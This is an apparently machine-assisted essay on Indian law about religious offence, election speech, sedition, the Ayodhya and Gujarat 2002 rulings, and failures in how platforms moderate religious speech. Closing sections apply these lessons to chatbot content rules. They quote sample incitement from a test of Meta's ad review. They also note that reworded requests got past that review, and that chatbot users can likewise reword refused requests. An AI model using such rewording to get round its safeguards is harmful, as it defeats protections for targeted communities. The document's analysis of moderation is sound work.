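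Suppose a candidate promises to extend to Christian Dalits the job quotas now open to Hindu Dalits, who belong to castes once treated as untouchable. A court should allow this under either reading of the law, because the promise concerns policy. If the candidate adds "so Christians must vote for me", the speech becomes a corrupt practice under the majority's reading. The dissenting judges would allow it unless the candidate was relying on his or her own faith or attacking a rival's. The majority left judges to decide from the evidence whether a speaker has made a religious appeal, so a cautious candidate may avoid the subject. A Hindu candidate who asks Hindus for votes because of their shared religion breaks the law under both readings. The 2017 ruling therefore did little to tighten the law on the most obvious appeals to the Hindu majority, and it increased the risk for candidates who try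 to organise a minority's votes.

Supreme Court Cases' *Latest Judgments* lists the 1995 decision among those overruled for limiting subsection (3). The seven judges had agreed to interpret only that subsection, so they did not reconsider the remarks about Hindutva.

### The Model Code in the 2024 election

During a campaign, the Election Commission of India, which runs national and state elections, relies on its Model Code of Conduct, a set of rules that parties have accepted but that has no statutory force of its own. The Code, as printed in the Commission's *Compendium of Instructions On Model Code of Conduct* (2024), forbids any "appeal to caste or communal feelings for securing votes", election propaganda in places of worship, and activity that may aggravate differences between communities. The Code applies to parties as well as candidates, and nobody has to prove that a candidate consented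 to a speech.

The Hindu reported that before the 2024 general election the Commission warned parties it would act against indirect breaches as well as direct ones. On 21 April Prime Minister Narendra Modi, of the BJP, gave a speech in Banswara, Rajasthan, and three opposition parties complained about it. According to BusinessLIVE's *India's poll panel orders parties to show restraint in campaign* (2024), the Congress party accused Modi of saying in recent speeches that Congress would seize Hindus' wealth and give it to Muslims, whom he called "infiltrators" and people with "more children". Modi later denied targeting Muslims, and Congress denied promising any such redistribution.

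The Commission asked the BJP's president, J. P. Nadda, to respond to the complaint against the prime minister. It had never before taken up a Model Code complaint against a prime minister, according to Udayavani's *EC Seeks BJP's Response on Allegation of Model Code Violation* (2024). On the same day, it asked Congress to answer BJP complaints about remarks by two Congress leaders. The Election Commission of India's *Commission's second Suo motu report on two month's enforcement of MCC* (2024) explains that the Commission wrote to party presidents because parties are primarily responsible for restraining their campaigners, although speakers remain responsible for what they say.

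The Commission gave its decision on 22 May, after five of the seven rounds of voting. This was 27 days after it had sought the replies, according to Deccan Herald's *EC directs BJP to desist from campaigning on religious communal lines*. It told Nadda that the party's defence was "not tenable" and that the party's leading campaigners must stop campaigning on religious or communal lines. It did not name Modi (The Wire, *Without Naming Modi, EC Tells BJP Star Campaigners to Stay Away*), and it imposed no penalty. An accurate account would therefore say that the Commission rejected the BJP's defence, but not that it formally found Modi guilty of a breach.

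Congress received a letter that day too. The Hindu reported that the Commission told the party not to give a false impression that the constitution might be abolished, and not to make potentially divisive statements about the make-up of the armed forces. The complaints behind the two letters were very different, though the letters may look even-handed. Congress was accused partly of exaggerating its opponent's plans, while its opponent was accused of turning voters against a religious minority.

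The Commission treated some other speakers more firmly. It barred the president of a regional party in Telangana from campaigning for 48 hours over statements at a press meeting. It also ordered the removal of an animated video posted by the BJP's Karnataka branch. The video showed two Congress leaders putting eggs in a nest. One egg stood for Muslims and hatched into a chick that pushed the others out. The branch posted the video on 4 May. Karnataka finished voting the following Tuesday, and JURIST's *India ruling party deletes X post targeting Muslims after Election Commission order* (2024) reports that the post had disappeared by Wednesday.

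### Criticising the government

The colonial offence of sedition, section 124A of the IPC, punished anyone who brought the government into hatred or contempt or excited "disaffection" towards it. In *Kedar Nath Singh v. State of Bihar* (1962), five judges of the Supreme Court upheld the section but narrowed it. They held that even very strong criticism of the government is lawful unless the speaker incites violence or intends to create public disorder, or the words tend to create it. The court still dismissed the appeal of Singh, a communist who had called police intelligence officers dogs and spoken of revolution.

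The Supreme Court applied the test more leniently in *Balwant Singh v. State of Punjab* (1995). In 1984, hours after Sikh bodyguards assassinated Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, two men stood outside a cinema in Chandigarh and shouted slogans for Khalistan, a proposed Sikh state, including one about driving Hindus out of Punjab. The court acquitted them of sedition and promoting enmity because they had shouted only a few times and nobody had responded.

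In May 2022 the Supreme Court put pending sedition cases on hold while the government reconsidered the law. The BNS then dropped the word "sedition". Its section 152 instead punishes anyone who purposely or knowingly excites secession, armed rebellion or "subversive activities", encourages "feelings of separatist activities", or endangers India's sovereignty, unity and integrity. The penalty is life imprisonment or up to seven years in prison, compared with life or up to three years for sedition.

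Contempt for a government is no longer part of the offence, and an explanation to section 152 protects criticism that seeks change by lawful means without exciting the activities the section lists. But the code does not define "subversive activities", and a speech about a religious minority's demand for self-rule could come close to encouraging separatist feelings. The 1962 test comes from a ruling on the old section, so courts must decide how much of it applies to section 152. In December 2024 the Rajasthan High Court quashed a section 152 case over a video sympathetic to a pro-Khalistan politician, and warned against using the section to suppress legitimate dissent. In August 2025 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a challenge to the section.

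Prosecutors can also charge critics with other offences. The Congress politician Pawan Khera faces charges for calling the prime minister "Narendra Gautamdas Modi", a play on the first name of the businessman Gautam Adani. On 30 November 2026 the Supreme Court reserved its order on Khera's request to end the case (Shrivastava, 2026, *Supreme Court Reserves Order On Pawan Khera's Plea Against Framing of Charges*).

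### What the Supreme Court found about Ayodhya

The Babri Masjid, a sixteenth-century mosque, stood in Ayodhya until a Hindu crowd demolished it in December 1992. Many Hindus believe that the god Ram was born at the site. In *M. Siddiq v. Mahant Suresh Das* (2019), five judges of the Supreme Court unanimously awarded the disputed land for a temple. They also ordered the authorities to give the Sunni Waqf Board, which represented the Muslim side, five acres elsewhere in Ayodhya for a mosque.

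The court did not find that Muslims had destroyed a temple to build the mosque, though people often say it did. Government archaeologists who dug at the site reported the remains of a large twelfth-century structure. The judges accepted that it was not Islamic and that its features suggested a Hindu religious building. But the archaeologists did not conclude that anyone had demolished it to make way for the mosque, and the judges noted that no evidence explained what had happened in the roughly four centuries between the two buildings.

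The judges held that they could not decide who owned the land on the basis of archaeology or faith, and relied mainly on evidence of possession and worship. Hindus had worshipped continuously in the outer courtyard. Both communities had contested the inner courtyard, and the Muslim side had not proved that it held it exclusively before 1857. The judges considered the Hindu claim stronger on the balance of probabilities.

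The court accepted that Hindus sincerely believe Ram was born there, but it did not rule that he was. One unnamed judge added a separate opinion that documents and testimony supported the belief that the mosque stood on the birthplace. All five judges held that Hindus broke the law by placing idols inside the mosque in 1949, and that the demolition in 1992 was a serious violation of the rule of law. In 2020 a trial court acquitted 32 people, including senior BJP leaders, of conspiring to demolish the mosque.

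### What the courts found about Gujarat in 2002

On 27 February 2002, a fire on a train at Godhra, in Gujarat, killed 59 people, many of them Hindu activists returning from Ayodhya. The violence that followed killed 790 Muslims and 254 Hindus, according to figures the national government gave Parliament in 2005. At the Gulberg Society, a housing complex in Ahmedabad, a mob killed 69 people, including Ehsan Jafri, a former Congress member of Parliament.

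His widow, Zakia Jafri, accused Modi, then Gujarat's chief minister, and more than 60 others of a larger conspiracy behind the violence. Investigators appointed by the Supreme Court found no prosecutable evidence against them and recommended closing the case. In *Zakia Ahsan Jafri v. State of Gujarat* (2022), three judges of the Supreme Court upheld the decision to accept that recommendation. They found no material to support a strong suspicion of a high-level conspiracy, and held that inaction or failure by some officials did not prove one.

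The judges were deciding whether there was enough evidence to prosecute, so their ruling acquitted nobody. It ended Jafri's attempt to have Modi and the others prosecuted, but it did not settle who bore political or moral responsibility for failing to stop the killing. In a 2004 ruling about the burning of a bakery in Vadodara, the Supreme Court had compared those in power to "modern day Neros" who looked elsewhere while women and children burned.

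Courts did convict people for particular attacks. In 2016 a trial court convicted 24 people over the Gulberg killings, though it rejected the charge that they had planned the attack. Another court convicted 32 people in 2012 over a massacre of Muslims at Naroda Patiya, also in Ahmedabad. The Gujarat High Court acquitted one of them, former state minister Maya Kodnani, in 2018.

The cause of the train fire is also disputed. A committee appointed by the railway ministry concluded that the fire was an accident, but the High Court ruled the committee's appointment illegal. In 2011, a trial court found that a group of Muslims had conspired to burn the coach and convicted 31 people. The High Court upheld the convictions in 2017.

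In the 2022 judgment, the Supreme Court also criticised people who had pursued the conspiracy allegation, saying they had kept "the pot boiling" and should face legal action. The next day Gujarat police detained Teesta Setalvad, an activist who had joined Jafri's appeal, on allegations of fabricating evidence. The court granted her interim bail that September.

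## What do critics say is wrong with the doctrine, and what is the reply?

Critics of India's law on religious offence mostly accept that the state may punish calls to violence. They object to a crime based on believers' feelings, because almost anyone can claim to be hurt and the police then have to respond. Defenders reply that deliberate insults do harm, that religious riots have killed many Indians, and that bad policing causes most of the injustice.

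### Macaulay's case for the law

Thomas Babington Macaulay, the British politician and historian who drafted the penal code in the 1830s, argued in his notes on the draft that the law should punish insults to religion because of the pain they cause. Even if a religion is false, he wrote, its followers' pain is real and can be as sharp as the pain of an assault. He thought the law should leave religious debate alone because it helps people find the truth. Insults don't, he argued, because they work equally well against true and false beliefs and mostly make believers hold their existing views more firmly.

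Macaulay also feared for British rule. In *The surprising history of global blasphemy law* (The Immanent Frame, 2024), the historian J. Barton Scott quotes him as saying that no other government had "so much to apprehend from religious excitement among the people". A few British Christians governed many millions of Hindus and Muslims, and a religious quarrel could grow into a revolt. Scott argues that the code was therefore meant to protect the colonial state, whereas modern hate speech laws aim to protect vulnerable groups. The draft restricted speech and pictures that might reach a crowd but left printed blasphemy alone. Scott attributes this to class, since educated people were trusted with books.

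The law's colonial origin is a weak objection by itself. Indian legislators, including Muhammad Ali Jinnah and Lajpat Rai, argued for section 295A in 1927, so it would be "simplistic to call it a British-made law", as the historian Neeti Nair (2018) writes in *Old Laws for New Reasons*. Macaulay's argument about pain also does not depend on British rule. Its weak point is the assumption that insult can be cleanly separated from debate. A reformer who calls a custom barbaric is insulting and debating at once, and so is a satirist who compares a god to a corrupt clerk.

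### Insult without danger

The constitution allows "reasonable restrictions" on speech "in the interests of" public order. In The Wire's *The Constitutional Case Against India's Blasphemy Law*, Delhi lawyer Gautam Bhatia argues that the judges who upheld section 295A in 1957 relied on the breadth of "in the interests of" and ignored "reasonable restrictions". In his view, a restriction is reasonable only if it is proportionate to the danger. Urging an armed mob to destroy public property is close enough to disorder to justify punishment, but a magazine article defending Maoist rebels is not. The judges never asked how close to disorder an insult had to be, because they presumed that a malicious insult to religion tends to cause disorder.

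Bhatia thinks the later cases on proximity and incitement destroyed the reasoning of the 1957 decision, but the section stayed in force because only a bench of seven or more judges can overrule a bench of five. A challenger would have to persuade two judges to refer the question to five, and those five to refer it to seven. Two politicians from rival parties, Subramanian Swamy and Ashish Khetan, challenged the section. Nair reports that the Supreme Court dismissed their petitions in 2016 because it saw no reason to reopen a question it had decided in 1957.

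Some of the case law has moved against Bhatia. He also relied on a 2011 decision that membership of a banned organisation is a crime only if the member incites or commits violence. Three judges overruled that decision in 2023 and criticised its use of American cases. Bhatia's argument does not depend on it, because the requirement of a close connection comes from a five-judge ruling of 1960.

A defender of the 1957 ruling can argue that legislatures often ban a type of conduct because it is usually dangerous, without requiring proof of danger each time. Drunk driving, for example, is a crime even when the driver gets home safely. The requirement of malice also keeps the offence narrow, as the Dhoni case showed. But Bhatia's argument is stronger, because alcohol impairs every driver, while a speaker's malice reveals little about how the audience will react. A spiteful essay in an obscure journal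 may be less likely to start a fight than a thoughtless joke told on a festival night.

Rajeev Dhavan, a senior advocate who has fought several cases under section 295A and wants it reviewed, told Nair that India still needs a narrower "public order law" for "extreme cases" of hate speech. The novelist Taslima Nasrin, who has faced complaints under both the Indian and Bangladeshi versions of the section, wants to abolish it, but she too makes an exception for speech that plainly calls for violence.

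### Staged outrage and the heckler's veto

Cherian George, a media scholar in Hong Kong, is more interested in what politicians do with the law. His *Regulating “Hate Spin”* (2016) defines hate spin as a political strategy of vilifying a group or manufacturing indignation to mobilise supporters and coerce opponents. Both forms can end in violence. A politician who incites a crowd against Muslims puts Muslims in danger. When activists stage outrage over a book, they put its author in danger, and the group that says it has been wronged becomes the aggressor.

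One of George's examples is "Three Hundred Ramayanas", an essay by A. K. Ramanujan, a scholar known for his love of the Ramayana. "Three Hundred Ramayanas" makes the undisputed point that the epic exists in many versions. Delhi University put the essay on a reading list in 2005. Hindu nationalist activists later assaulted the head of the history department and brought a civil suit, and the university dropped the essay because some readers might take offence.

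The publisher Penguin India also gave way. In 2010 it published *The Hindus*, by the American historian of religion Wendy Doniger. Dinanath Batra, a Hindu nationalist campaigner, took legal action against the book, and after four years Penguin agreed to pulp its remaining copies. Penguin blamed section 295A. George notes that no court had ever suppressed a historical work like Doniger's under that section, and thinks Penguin was more afraid of a mob attacking its staff. The attempt to suppress the book eventually failed. *Wounded religious sentiments and the law in India* (Oxford University Press, 2016) reports that it was always easy to find and that another edition has since come out in India.

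George argues that section 295A helps such campaigns because the police have to look into complaints. Activists can file complaints in several cities, and the target then has to answer to officials in each one. The pending case gives the activists publicity even if they are likely to lose. George compares banning offence to keep the peace with fighting arson by putting out every fire, including those in kitchens and kilns.

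Officials also find it hard to publicly tell religious hardliners that they are overreacting. The police worry mainly about disorder, so they pay more attention to people who might riot than to people who would write a letter. The result is a heckler's veto, in which a hostile audience silences a speaker by threatening trouble. The constitutional lawyer Bhairav Acharya traces it to the protests that produced section 295A. "The idea that government must bow to street protest was born here", he says in George's chapter *India*.

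The Supreme Court rejected the heckler's veto in 1989, when it told the state to protect a film screening from threats. A district officer facing an angry crowd with forty constables may still stop the screening and accept that the courts may object later. That decision can be defensible for one night if people would otherwise die, but it is much harder to defend as a permanent rule about which films people may see.

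Nair defends official caution on different grounds. In 2018, mobs killed at least 18 people after false rumours about child abductors spread on WhatsApp. The government demanded that WhatsApp act, and Nair observes that the usual defenders of free speech did not object. She concludes that fear of crowds cannot be dismissed as a colonial prejudice. But the rumours did not insult anyone's religion, so the killings are a poor argument for a law against insult. They do support a law against dangerous falsehoods, which India has in section 353 of the BNS.

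George concedes that repealing laws against insulting religion would not end staged outrage. The United States has no such law, yet opponents of a mosque in Murfreesboro, Tennessee, went to court and argued that Islam is not a religion. They lost, but the case put their claim on national television. Repeal would only deny such campaigners the help of the police. George also finds hate speech far more common in Indian national politics than in American, despite India's stricter laws. But the two countries differ in too many ways for this comparison to prove that the laws are to blame.

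George also expects little from laws against incitement, although he thinks they are necessary. The leaders of an organised campaign can speak mildly and hint at stories their supporters already know, while minor figures say the ugly things. In a 2014 speech in Uttar Pradesh, Modi said that Gujarat once had many riots but that its people now "know they have to live in peace". George takes this as a reference to the killings of 2002 and the idea that they had taught Muslims a lesson. No court would call it incitement, and a listener without those memories might hear only a boast about good government.

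### Punishment before a verdict

A person accused of one of these offences can suffer a good deal before any judge considers whether the words were criminal. Police in Madhya Pradesh arrested a college lecturer with no criminal record for forwarding WhatsApp messages that allegedly hurt religious feelings, and the lecturer was jailed on 28 April 2025. According to Court Book's *MP High Court grants bail to lecturer*, the judge who eventually granted bail said that an educated person should take more care over what they forward, but that the state could not keep someone in jail indefinitely for it. Better doctrine would do little for someone in that position, and Bhatia admits this. Scroll's *Why you must read Gautam Bhatiaʼs ‘Offend, Shock, and Disturbʼ* says he "notes ruefully" in his book on free speech that the failings of the legal system may limit what his theories can achieve.

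Two orders from 2026 show how much can depend on the judge and the stage of the case.

In the first case, Sandeep Kumar was hosting a seed company's cultural event in Seoni, a district of Madhya Pradesh. He recited a couplet about the Ramayana, in which the demon king Ravana abducts the goddess Sita and takes her to Lanka. In the couplet, the women of Lanka talk about what will follow, and one line says Sita will bring destruction. Some of the audience objected, and Kumar apologised on the spot. Police charged him under section 353 of the BNS (Pahwa, 2026, *'Words Not Proper But No Intent To Hurt Religious Sentiments'*).

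In July Justice Devnarayan Mishra of the state's High Court granted Kumar anticipatory bail, which protects a person from being held after an arrest. After examining the video, Mishra concluded that Kumar was narrating the fears of people in a story from a revered Hindu text, not attacking Sita. He said "the word selection may not be proper", but that nothing so far showed an intention to hurt anyone or cause disharmony. According to Counterpoint's *Indian court grants bail to man booked over remarks*, the prosecution had warned that bail might encourage remarks that hurt "the majority community". Mishra gave no opinion on whether Kumar was guilty, so the case against him continued.

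The second order came from a magistrate in Delhi on 17 September. Amita Sachdeva, a lawyer, had complained about posts by the social media user Karishma Aziz. The posts allegedly mocked a Hindu saint's views and disability, called Savarkar a traitor, praised the Mughal emperor Aurangzeb and compared Modi to a dog. The police told the court that the posts were obscene and targeted Hinduism, but that they were political or historical commentary, criticism and satire. The police had found "no evidence of deliberate attempt to incite communal disharmony", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Register case over ‘derogatory references’ to Hindu figures* (2026).

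The magistrate, Mridul Gupta, ordered them to register an FIR anyway. Gupta said that whether the posts were satire or a crime was a question for investigation, and that he had formed no view of the merits (Jha, *Delhi court orders FIR against Karishma Aziz over derogatory remarks*).

The orders do not contradict each other in law. Mishra had to decide whether to protect a man from custody, while Gupta had to decide whether a complaint described an offence that the police must investigate. If a complaint does, an FIR is compulsory under a rule that the Supreme Court laid down in 2013 and restated in April. Aziz's posts also sound much more hostile than Kumar's couplet. Even so, Mishra read the words in context and let his reading affect the outcome. In Delhi, the police had already concluded that the posts were satire, but Aziz still faced a criminal investigation.

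Other cases make the outcome look even less predictable. In July 2025 another judge of the Madhya Pradesh High Court refused anticipatory bail to the cartoonist Hemant Malviya over a caricature, captioned with religious references, of Modi and a Hindu nationalist organisation (Verdictum, *Madhya Pradesh High Court Denies Anticipatory Bail To Cartoonist*). The Supreme Court protected Malviya from arrest later that month. Sachdeva, the complainant in the Aziz case, has had mixed results in Delhi. According to a later judgment of the Delhi High Court, a magistrate declined to order an FIR over M. F. Husain's paintings of Hindu deities and instead gave the accused notice of a hearing. But in April 2026 a High Court judge called tweets that the journalist Rana Ayyub had posted between 2013 and 2017 "highly derogatory, inflammatory, and communal", and told the police and the platform X to deal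 with them (Newslaundry, *‘Highly derogatory, communal’: Delhi HC rebukes Rana Ayyub over old tweets*, 2026).

Critics also say that the law falls harder on minorities. George describes a double injustice in states that do not protect equality, where people who attack minorities go unpunished while the authorities treat what minorities say as intolerably offensive. But some complaints are about offence to minority religions. SabrangIndia's *Nazia Elahi Khan faces multiple FIRs over alleged hate speech* (2026) reports that in June 2026 police in and around Mumbai opened two cases against Khan, a BJP figure, over remarks about the Prophet in a podcast. Delhi police opened a case against three opposition politicians over a street skit about air pollution in which Santa Clauses fainted on the pavement. According to NDTV, the complaint described Santa as a revered religious icon for Christians.

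These cases show only that many kinds of people use the law. To find out whether the police apply it evenly, someone would have to compare arrests, time in custody and convictions for similar remarks about different religions. The Supreme Court's official reply, in April, was that the existing offences are adequate and enforcement is at fault. This is partly right, but a crime defined by malice and wounded feelings leaves an officer a lot of room to favour one side.

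### Does the law create the hurt?

Several historians and anthropologists argue that the law helps to produce the feelings it is supposed to protect. According to *Wounded religious sentiments and the law in India*, groups had a reason to put on violent displays of hurt after 1927, because such displays could serve as evidence that an opponent had committed a crime. Lazzaretti and Frøystad, in *Beyond Courtrooms and Street Violence*, add that complainants now routinely describe their hurt in phrases copied from the penal code. They cite work by the anthropologist Asad Ali Ahmed on Pakistan, which inherited the same code and later added harsher sections.

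Some Indian lawyers have reached a similar view from experience. In 2002 the House of Lords asked Soli Sorabjee, then India's attorney general, how the code had worked. He replied, as quoted by Scott, that it had led "fundamentalists" to "invoke the criminal machinery against each other's religions". The lawyer Abhinav Sekhri writes in *Regulating Religious Expression* (The India Forum, 2023) that many people in 1927 already thought section 295A was worse than the problem it addressed.

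The copied phrases are weak evidence about anyone's feelings. People reporting a crime naturally use the words that make it a crime, and a burglary victim's statement may also sound like the statute. The timing also casts doubt on the idea that the law alone produced hurt feelings. Nair says in Paul's interview *Hurt sentiments and majoritarian politics* that such cases were "few and far between" before 1947, although the code had been in force since the 1860s. Lazzaretti and Frøystad themselves mention religious polarisation, wider political participation and digital media as causes of the later increase.

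They also point out that most quarrels never reach the police. Frøystad studied one in Kanpur over a broken tile with a deity's image on it, and it ended in reluctant forgiveness. There is good evidence that the law rewards people for voicing hurt in a certain way, but much weaker evidence that it creates the hurt.

In a 2009 essay on the Danish cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad, the anthropologist Saba Mahmood argued that many secular observers misunderstood the hurt the cartoons caused because they thought of religion as a set of opinions, which a person can view with detachment. Many devout Muslims try to model their own conduct on the Prophet's, down to small habits, and feel close to him much as they would to a relative. Mahmood called the damage that mockery does to this relationship a moral injury. Her account is a strong answer to anyone who thinks all religious outrage is staged.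 But it is not a defence of section 295A, because Mahmood doubted that courts could repair such an injury and put more hope in a change in the majority's attitudes.

### Protecting dignity instead

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends laws against hate speech, but not laws against religious offence. In *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), he uses "dignity" to mean a person's standing as an equal member of society. A poster calling Muslims vermin attacks that standing by telling Muslims that they cannot count on decent treatment from their neighbours, and telling bigots that others share their views. Waldron does not think the law should protect people from feeling offended, however deeply. On this view, the state may punish the poster but must tolerate a cartoon that mocks the Prophet.

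Many believers would reply that their faith is part of who they are, so an attack on it is an attack on them. Waldron answers that nobody could criticise any belief if its holders could treat every criticism as an attack on their identity. This seems right, though some cases remain hard. A cartoon of the Prophet with a bomb might be a comment on doctrine or a claim that all Muslims are terrorists, and people will disagree about which.

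India's Law Commission took a position partly like Waldron's in its 267th report, published in 2017. It argued that incitement to violence should not be the only test of hate speech, because speech that incites nobody can still marginalize a group. It proposed two new offences. One covered gravely threatening words meant to cause fear, and advocacy of hatred that incites violence. The other covered words that cause fear or alarm, or provoke violence. Both applied to grounds such as sexual orientation and disability as well as religion. Parliament left them out of the BNS, which it passed in 2023. They would have been added to the law without replacing section 295A, so they would not have met the critics' main objection. George thinks laws against discrimination would help minorities more than any law about speech.

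### What a spec can borrow

The courts' attention to context is useful to people writing rules for chatbots. Suppose a user asks for a scene in which the women of Lanka discuss Sita. A filter that flags hostile words near a goddess's name would block the line about destruction. A model that processes the whole request can recognize that a character is speaking, as Justice Mishra did from the video. It can also apply Waldron's distinction, because the text itself usually shows whether it attacks a belief or the standing of the people who hold it.

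The standard of likely harm also carries over to language models, within limits. A request for slogans to shout outside a mosque tonight carries more risk than a request for a history of such slogans, and a model can tell the two apart from their wording. Coded language is harder to judge, because George's account of organised hate campaigns implies that a model will often see only one harmless-looking piece of a larger message and will miss the meaning unless it knows the local references.

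A user's malice is a poor test of whether a chatbot should help. Courts can call witnesses and read private messages, and they still disagree about what a speaker meant. A model has only the conversation. An agitator who knows the rule will ask politely for a "critical essay", while someone who has just left a strict religious family may type something furious. A rule based on malice would help the agitator and refuse the person who left. A stated purpose should still count, though the lack of a stated bad purpose doesn't show that the user has a good one. If a user says a leaflet is meant to frighten the Muslim families next door, the model should not write it.

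The crowd's reaction is an even worse guide. If a developer tightened its rules whenever complaints rose, the best-organised complainants would in effect decide the rules, and the model would joke only about religions whose followers don't complain. Users also have no court to appeal to when a model refuses their request, whereas an Indian film-maker can at least hope that the Supreme Court will restore a blocked film.

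George's question about who would suffer the violence helps to separate this from likely harm. The chance that a text might move its readers to attack a group is a reason not to write it. If the danger is that offended people will attack the author or have the author arrested, the author bears the risk and can decide whether to take it. A model asked for the verse about Ganesha's fees could write it and mention that people in India have faced criminal cases over milder jokes.

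## What happened when platforms moderated religious speech in India?

Facebook, Twitter and the streaming services had to decide what Indians could say about religion years before chatbot developers did, and they sometimes allowed too much and sometimes removed too much. Facebook left up a politician's call to shoot Muslim refugees but removed a post warning of violence against Sikhs. Twitter hid a magazine's account at the government's request, and Amazon and Netflix cut or withdrew dramas after offended viewers went to the police.

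The companies were lenient towards powerful people, removed material on demand, covered Indian languages poorly and did not disclose their reasons. All four failures could recur in language models, which write text instead of hosting it, though some would take a different form. Most of these episodes became public because an employee leaked a document or a user complained, so they show how moderation went wrong but not how often.

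### The politician Facebook was slow to ban

T. Raja Singh, a BJP legislator from the southern state of Telangana, said on Facebook that Rohingya Muslim refugees from Myanmar should be shot. He also called Muslims traitors and threatened to raze mosques. Activists had been reporting his speeches since 2019, according to the Reuters Institute's *As religious riots grow in India, critics accuse Facebook of fanning the flames*. In March 2020 Facebook's moderation staff concluded that Singh was a "dangerous individual" under the company's rules and recommended a permanent ban. He was still on Facebook and Instagram that August.

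On 14 August The Wall Street Journal reported that Ankhi Das, Facebook's top policy executive and chief lobbyist in India, had opposed applying the hate speech rules to Singh and at least three other Hindu nationalist individuals or groups. The newspaper said Das had told staff that punishing politicians close to the ruling party "would damage the company's business prospects in the country", quoted in Reuters' *Facebook employees ‘internally question policy after India content controversy’* (2020).

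Facebook denied any political bias, and the head of its Indian business, Ajit Mohan, told employees that the claim was "inaccurate and without merit". *Integrity or Influence?*, a Harvard case study that draws on leaked company documents, reports that managers said the Indian policy team's view was only one of several considered when deciding on a ban. Some employees were unconvinced. One pointed out that India's competition regulator had approved Facebook's investment in the telecoms company Jio in two months, while Facebook had already spent more than six months considering Singh's case.

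Facebook banned Singh on 3 September. He called the ban "an intentional move against the BJP", according to Dawn (2020). Das resigned on 27 October, and the official reason was to pursue public service.

The delay is good evidence that Facebook was lenient, because its staff had recommended a ban in March and the company acted less than three weeks after the story appeared. It is weaker evidence of why Facebook was lenient, since the leaked discussion does not show what the other teams had advised. A few cases also cannot show that Facebook generally favoured the BJP, whose lawmakers were accusing it of censoring nationalists. To settle that, someone would have to compare how Facebook treated Singh with how it treated equally abusive politicians from other parties.

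Facebook had a conflict of interest because the same department helped set the rules and managed relations with governments. Alex Stamos, the company's former security chief, had called this a core problem three months before the story broke.

A chatbot does not host Singh's posts, so favouritism would come from its rules or training rather than from a delayed ban. If the people who lobby Indian ministers can also soften a spec's wording on the ruling party, the model could become gentler about that party with every user, and there would be no individual decision for an employee to leak. Outsiders would find this favouritism easier to detect than Facebook's, because anyone can ask a model a hundred times for a satirical verse about Modi and a hundred times for one about Rahul Gandhi, and count the refusals. Nobody studying Facebook could make such a direct comparison, because no two politicians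 had posted the same words to the same audience.

### What Facebook missed in Hindi, Bengali and Punjabi

The New York Times' *In India, Facebook Struggles to Combat Misinformation and Hate Speech* describes how a Facebook researcher opened an account on 4 February 2019 to see what the site was like for a person living in Kerala, in southern India. For three weeks the researcher followed every recommendation from Facebook's software, joining groups and watching videos. Ten days in, a militant attack in Kashmir killed more than 40 Indian soldiers. The feed filled with anti-Muslim posts, false rumours and gore, including a picture of a man holding another man's bloodied head.

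The researcher acknowledged that these were not average weeks, and one account cannot represent hundreds of millions of users. But the experiment isolated the effect of Facebook's recommendations, because the researcher made no choices beyond accepting them. Facebook said the study led it to analyze its recommendations more deeply and change them. A chatbot has no groups to recommend, but a model that uses past conversations to infer what a user wants could drift in a similar way, giving someone who has shown hostility to Muslims steadily more anti-Muslim content.

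Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed the study in 2021 along with many other internal documents. Some described posts that compared Muslims to pigs and dogs, or falsely claimed that the Quran tells men to rape female relatives. Researchers wrote that much of this was "never flagged or actioned" because Facebook lacked Hindi and Bengali classifiers, the programs that pick out posts likely to break the rules. Iyengar adds in *Partisanship, employee dissent and 'dead bodies'* that Facebook's automated systems could not handle most of India's 22 officially recognised languages.

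Facebook replied that it had invested heavily in detecting hate speech in several languages, including Hindi and Bengali, and had halved the amount people saw in 2021. By then it also had classifiers for four Indian languages, according to *Facebook has struggled to curb divisive content in India* (Saaliq and Pathi, 2021). The reduction was not specific to India, so it does not address the researchers' complaint about posts there.

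People who understood the language also made mistakes, as a case from Punjab shows. In November 2020 a Facebook user shared a 17-minute interview from a Punjabi-language broadcaster, in which a professor criticised the BJP and the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh (RSS), a Hindu nationalist organisation close to the party. The user added that the RSS was threatening to kill Sikhs and repeat the massacres of 1984. After a single complaint, a human reviewer removed the post under the rule against supporting dangerous organisations. Facebook then automatically restricted the user's account and refused to hear an appeal, citing staff shortages during the pandemic.

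The user appealed to the Oversight Board, which Facebook had set up to review its moderation decisions. Facebook restored the post only after the Board selected the case. Facebook admitted that the post did not praise any group on its list of dangerous organisations, and it could not identify which words had led the reviewer to remove the post. It blamed the length and complexity of the video and said that reviewers cannot always watch a video in full.

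In *Punjabi concern over the RSS in India*, decided in April 2021, the Oversight Board overturned Facebook's original decision to remove a post, with no recorded dissent. The Board noted that Facebook had not translated its public rules or its moderators' instructions into Punjabi, which about 30 million people in India speak. It also worried about mistakes that silence minorities who criticise a government. It could not tell from one case whether the reviewer was biased.

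The Board was right to restore the post, but a chatbot should not necessarily write it. The user claimed that Modi had once been president of the RSS, but he had been one of its full-time workers and never its head. A model that wrote the same post would be making the false claim itself. It could instead help the user write an angry warning about violence against Sikhs and correct the claim about Modi.

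Weak language coverage is the failure most likely to recur in a chatbot. A single model can work in dozens of languages without a separate classifier for each, so the gap should be narrower than Facebook's was. But a developer that trains and tests its rules mostly in English will still miss a lot. The professor's interview was captioned "Ram Naam Satya Hai", roughly "the name of Ram is truth". Hindus chant this at funerals, and some Hindu nationalists have allegedly used it as a threat. A model might put the phrase into a threatening slogan if it has learned only the funeral meaning, or refuse to help a family with an obituary if it has learned only the threat.

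In 2024, Meta (formerly Facebook) was still approving advertisements that contained crude incitement. During that year's general election, the campaign group Ekō and India Civil Watch International submitted 22 advertisements in English, Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Kannada. Ekō's *Meta fails to stop violent and inflammatory AI-generated ads targeting Indian voters* (2024) reports that Meta approved 14 within a day. One said that Muslims had attacked a Ram temple and must burn. Another demanded the execution of an opposition politician. Meta rejected five for hate speech or incitement, and three because the accounts might need authorisation to run political advertisements.

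The researchers withdrew all the advertisements before anyone could see them. Meta told Storyboard18 that it also checks advertisements after they go live, and that it could not comment on these because the researchers had deleted them so quickly. A later check might have caught some. Ekō did not break down the results by language, so it is unclear whether the Kannada advertisements were approved more often than the English ones, but a reviewer does not need local knowledge to reject a call to burn people.

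When Meta rejected an advertisement, the researchers could change a few words or the picture and resubmit it. According to Ekō, Meta took less than 12 hours to approve a variant that called for burning Muslim places of worship. A chatbot user can similarly reword a refused request in seconds.

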